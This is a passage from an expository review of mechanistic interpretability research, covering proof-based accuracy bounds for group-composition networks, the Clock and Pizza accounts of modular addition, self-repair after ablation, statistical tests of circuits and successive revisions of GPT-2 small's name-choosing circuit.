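Under the ρ-set account, the second step takes very little computation. Substituting the formulas for the three lists shows that the score depends only on *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹. Changing the pair of inputs therefore only changes which permutation gets which of the 120 scores, so the program needs to run the ideal network only once.

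Testing every input took 2.20 seconds per network on average, while the ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds. This speed advantage should grow with the size of the group. For a network with *m* neurons and a group with |*G*| elements, the computation needed to test every input grows as *m*|*G*|³, because each of the |*G*|² input pairs requires a score for |*G*| candidates. The computation needed for the ρ-set program grows as *m*|*G*|². Doubling the size of the group therefore multiplies the first amount by eight and the second by four.

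The true accuracy averaged 100%, and the ρ-set bounds averaged 50.4%. About half the networks had a bound near 100%, and most of the rest had a bound of 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that they departed from the explanation in two ways. In some, the neurons of a circuit didn't share a vector *a*. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron covering them. The 55 networks with neither defect had an average bound of 91.7% and accounted for nearly all of the overall average.

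The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network, but it isn't necessarily false, since all 100 networks had the pattern that Stander and colleagues described. The account leaves so much undetermined that a program assuming the worst case can't prove a useful bound. Wu and colleagues also admit that someone might write a better program for it, because there is no formal procedure for translating an explanation into a program. A tight bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, while a bound of zero is only weak evidence against it. With interventions, by contrast, Wu and colleagues think a failed prediction can count heavily against an explanation but a successful one may show little.

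Wu and colleagues discovered the two kinds of exception only because they couldn't prove good bounds. If they had relied on the patterns in single neurons, they would have concluded that they understood all 100 networks.

### Clocks and pizzas

A similar dispute arose over addition modulo a fixed number, the task used earlier to compare the lengths of explanations. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer did this by placing the numbers around a circle, much like the hours on a clock, adding the angles of the two inputs and reading off the answer. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this is their matrix algorithm applied to addition, since a 2×2 matrix can represent a rotation of the circle.

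Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and concluded that some of them used a different algorithm. In their Pizza algorithm, the network averages the positions of the two inputs instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which narrow slice the midpoint falls in. The two algorithms give a candidate *c* these scores:

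Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *a* and *b* are the inputs, and *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with different spacings.

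Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. In a transformer with attention fixed at a constant value, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the inputs. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. In a transformer with ordinary attention, the correct answer's score depended much less on distance. When they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, they found a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. But only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, so many of the others may have used neither algorithm.

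McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. A number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13, must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to one coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and only one number below 91 belongs to both cosets. A prime such as 59 has no useful cosets, but each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together when the numbers are arranged in a circle and counted in steps of a certain size. The researchers call these groups approximate cosets. Neurons with different step sizes respond to different groups, and together they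 identify the answer.

The abstraction covers two algorithms but is specific enough to yield a numerical prediction that can be tested. The number of different step sizes a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers confirmed this for transformers and for other networks with trained embeddings. They also conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group. This conjecture has less support so far, because for permutations they rely on Stander and colleagues' account, which was too incomplete to prove a useful bound.

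Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that ordinary training produces the Clock algorithm at all. They grouped neurons by step size and studied the shape formed by each group's inputs to ReLU. A Clock network should produce a circle, because only the sum of the angles matters, and a Pizza network should produce a filled disc. They found nearly identical discs in both kinds of transformer, including the trained models that Zhong and colleagues published. A simpler network that received its two inputs separately produced a torus, the surface of a ring, which becomes a disc when projected onto two dimensions.

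This is good evidence that the networks begin the calculation in the same way. It is less clear that they use the same algorithm throughout, because Zhong and colleagues had found differences in the final scores. Two networks could form the same disc and then process it differently.

Other researchers have started to explain why training produces these structures. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, training drives each neuron to use a single irreducible representation. It also shows that each of the neuron's lists comes to depend on only two vectors within that representation, much as in Wu and colleagues' formulas. The theorem applies to networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU and that train on every possible pair, so it doesn't directly cover the networks in the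 dispute. It also doesn't fully settle which representations a network will learn, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem.

### Why proofs are hard to scale

The S₅ networks were unusually easy to compare. Both teams had studied the same task and design, and mathematicians already had a complete theory of the group. A computer could also check all 14,400 inputs in about two seconds, so researchers could compare each bound with the true accuracy. Even in the number-picking task, Gross and colleagues could feasibly check every input only for lists of up to four numbers. A proof also requires an exact definition of a right answer, which doesn't exist for much of what people want from a language model.

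Gross and colleagues identify a deeper obstacle, which they call compounding structureless noise. An explanation usually leaves small errors with no apparent pattern. In practice these tend not to build up as they pass through a network, but a proof has to allow for them doing so unless someone can explain why they don't. In the number-picking transformers, attention depends on a product of several matrices. Simplifying the whole product caused only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately would have made the proof shorter, but the worst possible combination of errors was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. These transformers had only one layer, and a large language model has many more places for such errors to combine.

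There may often be no short reason why the errors cancel out, in which case a better explanation of the algorithm wouldn't help. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates might work for larger networks but, unlike a proof of 100% accuracy, they wouldn't rule out rare failures.

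## Testing and revising an explanation

Proofs like those for the S₅ networks aren't yet practical for language models, so researchers test explanations of these models by experiment and correct them as they go. Hu and colleagues propose a scheme for doing this. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and add five principles, each of which rules out a tempting inference.

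| Principle | Inference it blocks |
|---|---|
| Treat the chosen unit as a hypothesis | A method found something in single neurons, so the computation is organised in neurons |
| Separate information that is present from information that is used | A probe can read a property off a layer, so the network uses it |
| Separate causal relevance from causal role | Removing a part changes the output, so we know what the part does |
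| Separate roles from organisation | We know what each part does, so we know how the parts work together |
| Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the unit | The explanation holds under one set of conditions, so it holds in general |

### From measurement to mechanism

Even the phenomenon being explained can depend on how it is measured. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on the same task. The prompts differed, and the scoring may have too, since Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name scored higher than the wrong one. An explanation of the model's failures would therefore have to cover about a fifth of the prompts in the 2026 study but less than 1% of those in Wang and colleagues' study.

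Evidence is mixed on whether single units are the right level at which to explain a network. Hu and colleagues cite one study of networks in which a unit's selectivity sometimes poorly predicted its importance for the task, and another that found single units that changed behaviour when manipulated. They recommend checking neighbouring levels. For example, after finding a selective neuron, researchers can test whether the rest of the population carries the same information.

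A model can contain information that it doesn't use. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 into February in later layers. The model also represents the months as a circle, which might suggest that it moves six steps around the circle instead. When they patched activations from "6+8=" into questions about months, the model usually answered "February", and patching in the other direction usually produced 14. Patching from month questions that the model got wrong still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result.

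To show how roles differ from organisation, Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. When scientists briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side can therefore maintain this activity and restore it in the other, which recordings alone would not have shown.

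Under the last principle, researchers revisit their choice of unit. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms of some circuits stay fairly consistent through training and across model sizes, although the components that carry them out change. For such circuits, an explanation in terms of particular heads would be too detailed.

### Self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how the rest of a network reacts to an ablation. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the right token's logit. If no later part reacts, ablating the head should change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Self-repair is the difference:

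self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary training text, mainly for attention heads in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it more than made up for removing the head, so the model did better without it.

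Other components do not have to take over for this to happen. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′, which enlarges everything that remains:

Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × Δdirect effect

If the original logit is 15 and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale is therefore enough to produce the self-repair in the earlier example. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect. The effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the last layer of a small Pythia model, setting the output to zero could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's direct effect on that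 logit was positive.

A network can therefore compensate for an ablation without having a backup built for the purpose.

### Matching the claim to the experiment

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether two things occur together. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether changing one thing changes another on average. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether a change would have altered the result in a particular case. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one.

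| Result | What it supports | What it doesn't yet support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts from a layer whether the model will refuse a request | Information about refusal is present in the layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses | The intervention works under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the intervention will work on new attempts to evade it |
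| A certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | The change works for that run | It works for other prompts |
| Patching a set of components changes a behaviour | The set is one way to change the behaviour | The behaviour requires these components, or no others can produce it |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They found that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. A typical case was a patching experiment described as finding "the circuit". When they excluded claims that depended only on such conventional wording, the figure fell to 47%.

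These percentages are rough. Language models did most of the coding, and seven of them agreed less about how strongly the claims were worded than the researchers had required in advance. When the main coder, Claude Opus 4.5, reclassified the claims through an automated procedure, it found a gap in only 41.9% of them. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers might interpret a claim, not whether the findings are wrong.

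They may also overstate how hard counterfactuals are to check in a neural network. They call such claims largely unverifiable without further supervision, but anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with a component removed and see what happens. It is harder to generalize from individual runs to new inputs, or to show that one working set of components is the only one.

### Severe tests

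Vilas and colleagues recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. Researchers should ask how likely their method was to show that a proposed mechanism is absent if it is absent. Suppose a true explanation passes a test 95% of the time. If false explanations pass 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by 19, compared with only about 1.06 if false explanations pass 90% of the time.

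By this standard, the fifteen sentence templates could not distinguish between the two rules for choosing a name, but the passages in which both names occur twice were a much more severe test. Trying a test on untrained networks directly checks its severity, and both non-linear alignment maps and automatic feature labels failed this check.

Researchers can also check a method for testing explanations by trying it on networks whose algorithm is known. The check must include false explanations as well as the true one, because a method that accepted every explanation would also accept the true one.

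### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for circuits into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the examples, to within 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** after researchers remove the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
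- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that researchers have added to the circuit.

They tried these tests on six circuits. A compiler called Tracr had built two of them from short programs, so their algorithms were known. The other four came from trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
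| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating a sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Choosing between Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Giving a year later than another | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't show a clear departure from the ideal. With too few examples, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit whose results were far too high on half the examples and far too low on the rest would pass, while one whose results were always slightly too low would fail.

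Two easier tests require evidence that the circuit does better than random ones. The circuit for Mary and John was significantly more faithful to GPT-2 small than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing it also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But in tests that replaced activations with ones from altered sentences, removing the entire model did less damage than removing this circuit. Shi and colleagues concluded that a circuit can't be judged by damage alone.

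### The revisions of one circuit

Wang and colleagues originally proposed that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate Token Heads at the second "John" attend to the first and record its position. S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". These heads therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it.

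Wang and colleagues tested what information the earlier heads pass on. Patching in a false position for the first "John" lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Patching in different names at the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The earlier heads therefore mainly pass on the position of a name rather than the name itself.

The first problem for the account was that removing the Name Mover Heads barely hurt performance. Wang and colleagues added eight Backup Name Mover Heads to the circuit, only four of which had closely resembled Name Mover Heads before those were removed. This made the circuit more complete but didn't explain why the backup heads compensated for the loss. They suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. If so, networks trained without dropout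 shouldn't compensate in this way.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, didn't fit the three-step algorithm because they lowered the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that they help the model hedge its predictions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues replaced this guess with a mechanism in *Copy Suppression* (2023). When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

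This revision made predictions about far more than sentences about two people. If head 10.7 suppresses copying in general, its weights should suppress most tokens in the vocabulary when the head attends to them. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and this preserved 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text. They don't explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

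Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation. Once the Name Mover Heads stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so they stop lowering its score. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the self-repair in this task, and the remaining backup heads work differently. McDougall and colleagues also found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

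*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) re-examines this apparent self-repair by swapping the outputs of two Name Mover Heads at strengths from a quarter of a full swap to four times a full swap. At half strength the heads' original signal should cancel out, at full strength it reverses, and at four times full strength it is reversed and seven times its original size. An ordinary ablation tests only one strength. If a later head always counteracts a fixed share of the signal, its response should stay proportional to the signal at every strength, and the explanation wouldn't need to assume that the head detects damage. Earlier studies had already assigned the heads their roles, so the researchers couldn't choose roles to suit their results.

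The circuit may also handle more than names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that most of the circuit's components also appear in the circuit for a task about coloured objects, in which the model has to give the colour of one of several objects described earlier. This suggests that some heads perform general operations. The model did poorly on the new task, and the researchers designed interventions to investigate why. This is a more demanding use of the original explanation than applying it to more sentences about Mary and John.

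In 2024, Shi and colleagues found that they could remove about 20% of the circuit's connections with little loss of faithfulness. The circuit was also incomplete, because removing it did not remove all the relevant information. Researchers still used the original classes of heads, and *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) started its case study from them.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) questioned whether heads are the right unit of explanation. It looked for small subspaces that control the choice of name in six models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Reversing the subspace reversed the answer in every model, while reversing the main direction of variation in the activations had no effect. In GPT-2 small, removing the subspace at the second "John" was enough to bring performance close to chance. In the other five models, performance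 stayed well above chance unless the subspace was removed at both the second "John" and the end of the sentence. These results extend the explanation to models with different heads. However, the data showed no natural cutoff for the subspaces' size, so the researchers chose it based on the effect they wanted to capture.

The number of heads involved also varies. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) searched for the smallest set of heads that reaches 0.9 on its measure of circuit performance. It found a set of three for GPT-2 small, but two for each of five models with the same design that another group had trained from different random starting points. Because those five agree, the training recipe may matter more than the starting point. These small sets don't replace the 26 heads, which also explain where the Name Mover Heads get their information.

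A circuit can match the model's average performance without making the same mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore examines whether circuits explain a model's errors. It revises the published circuit by adding and deleting heads at particular word positions, and accepts a smaller circuit only if that circuit still agrees with the model closely enough. Vilas and colleagues had similarly argued that a good explanation of factual recall should distinguish between failures that occur because the model never learned a fact and failures caused by how someone phrased the question.

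### Finding where an explanation works

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to find the inputs behind a middling IIA score:

1. Keep only inputs that the network gets right, so that failed swaps count against the explanation and not the network.
2. Find a candidate alignment for one of the explanation's variables.
3. Swap the variable between every pair of inputs, in both directions. Link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output, and search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
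4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

They first trained a network the size of GPT-2 small to evaluate "(*A* and *B*) or *C*", where each letter is true or false. Their starting hypothesis had only one variable, the final answer. An alignment in layer 7 had an IIA of about 78%. In one of the buckets, "*A* and *B*" was false for nearly every input, so the answer nearly always equaled *C*. This suggested that layer 7 stored *C* rather than the final answer.

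A calculation supports this diagnosis. If the location stores only *C*, a swap fails when *C* is false in the source input and the two inputs differ on "*A* and *B*". When each letter is true half the time, this happens in 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16 of cases, which gives an IIA of 81%, close to the observed score.

Li and colleagues saw from the failures of the first hypothesis that it lacked a separate variable for "*A* and *B*". They added one and found a nearly perfect alignment for it, then split it into *A* and *B* in a second round. They concluded that the network follows the formula "(*A* and *B*) or *C*" and not "(*A* or *C*) and (*B* or *C*)", which always gives the same answers.

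The method was also tested on a language model, Gemma 2 2B. The model reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model tracks the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs were linked, but the hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one. Inputs selected by a classifier that used only position had an interchange intervention accuracy of 90%, and those selected by a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98%. Other researchers had already found by hand that the hypothesis fails in the middle of the list, but this method found it automatically and drew a more accurate boundary.

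High scores within a bucket can be misleading. Li and colleagues tested an alignment for the language spoken in a city. Its overall IIA was only 14.3%, but its IIA within buckets of mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking cities was about 98%. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so an alignment with no effect would score just as well. Li and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure of the alignment, which separates a few large language groups without representing language in general. The scores for Gemma are better evidence, because the position varies within the bucket.

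The method needs a task and a candidate explanation to start from, and Li and colleagues have mostly tested explanations with a single variable. Because the method keeps only correct answers, it also can't explain the network's errors.

### When a revision is progress

Limiting an explanation to the inputs where it works always raises its score. A revision is better supported if it keeps what the old explanation got right and makes a new prediction that could have failed but proved correct. This standard is stricter than the formal test for ad hoc hypotheses.

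Copy suppression clearly meets this standard, because it replaced a guess about two odd heads with predictions about the whole vocabulary. The boundary that Li and colleagues found in Gemma partly meets it, because it holds for new inputs of the same kind, but the revised hypothesis doesn't explain why the middle of a list should be different. Defending the language alignment by limiting it to English-speaking cities would only protect it from refutation, since the limited claim predicts almost nothing.

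The value of a revision may become clear only later. When Wang and colleagues added the backup heads to their explanation, they were mostly describing an awkward result, but the addition led others to measure self-repair elsewhere and find some of its causes.

Hu and colleagues say that a study may address only some of their principles, in any order. Feucht and colleagues came close to addressing all of them in a single paper. They tested whether the model used the circle of months, assigned 28 neurons specific roles in performing addition, and found the same mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. But they studied only one model, so they couldn't show that other models work the same way.

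A single team is also likely to be limited by its own choices of prompts and measures. It can hold out some test sentences and fix its predictions in advance, but other teams are more likely to try conditions it didn't think of. This is easier if the original team reports what it left untested. Wang and colleagues, for example, listed checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads that they had skipped for lack of time.
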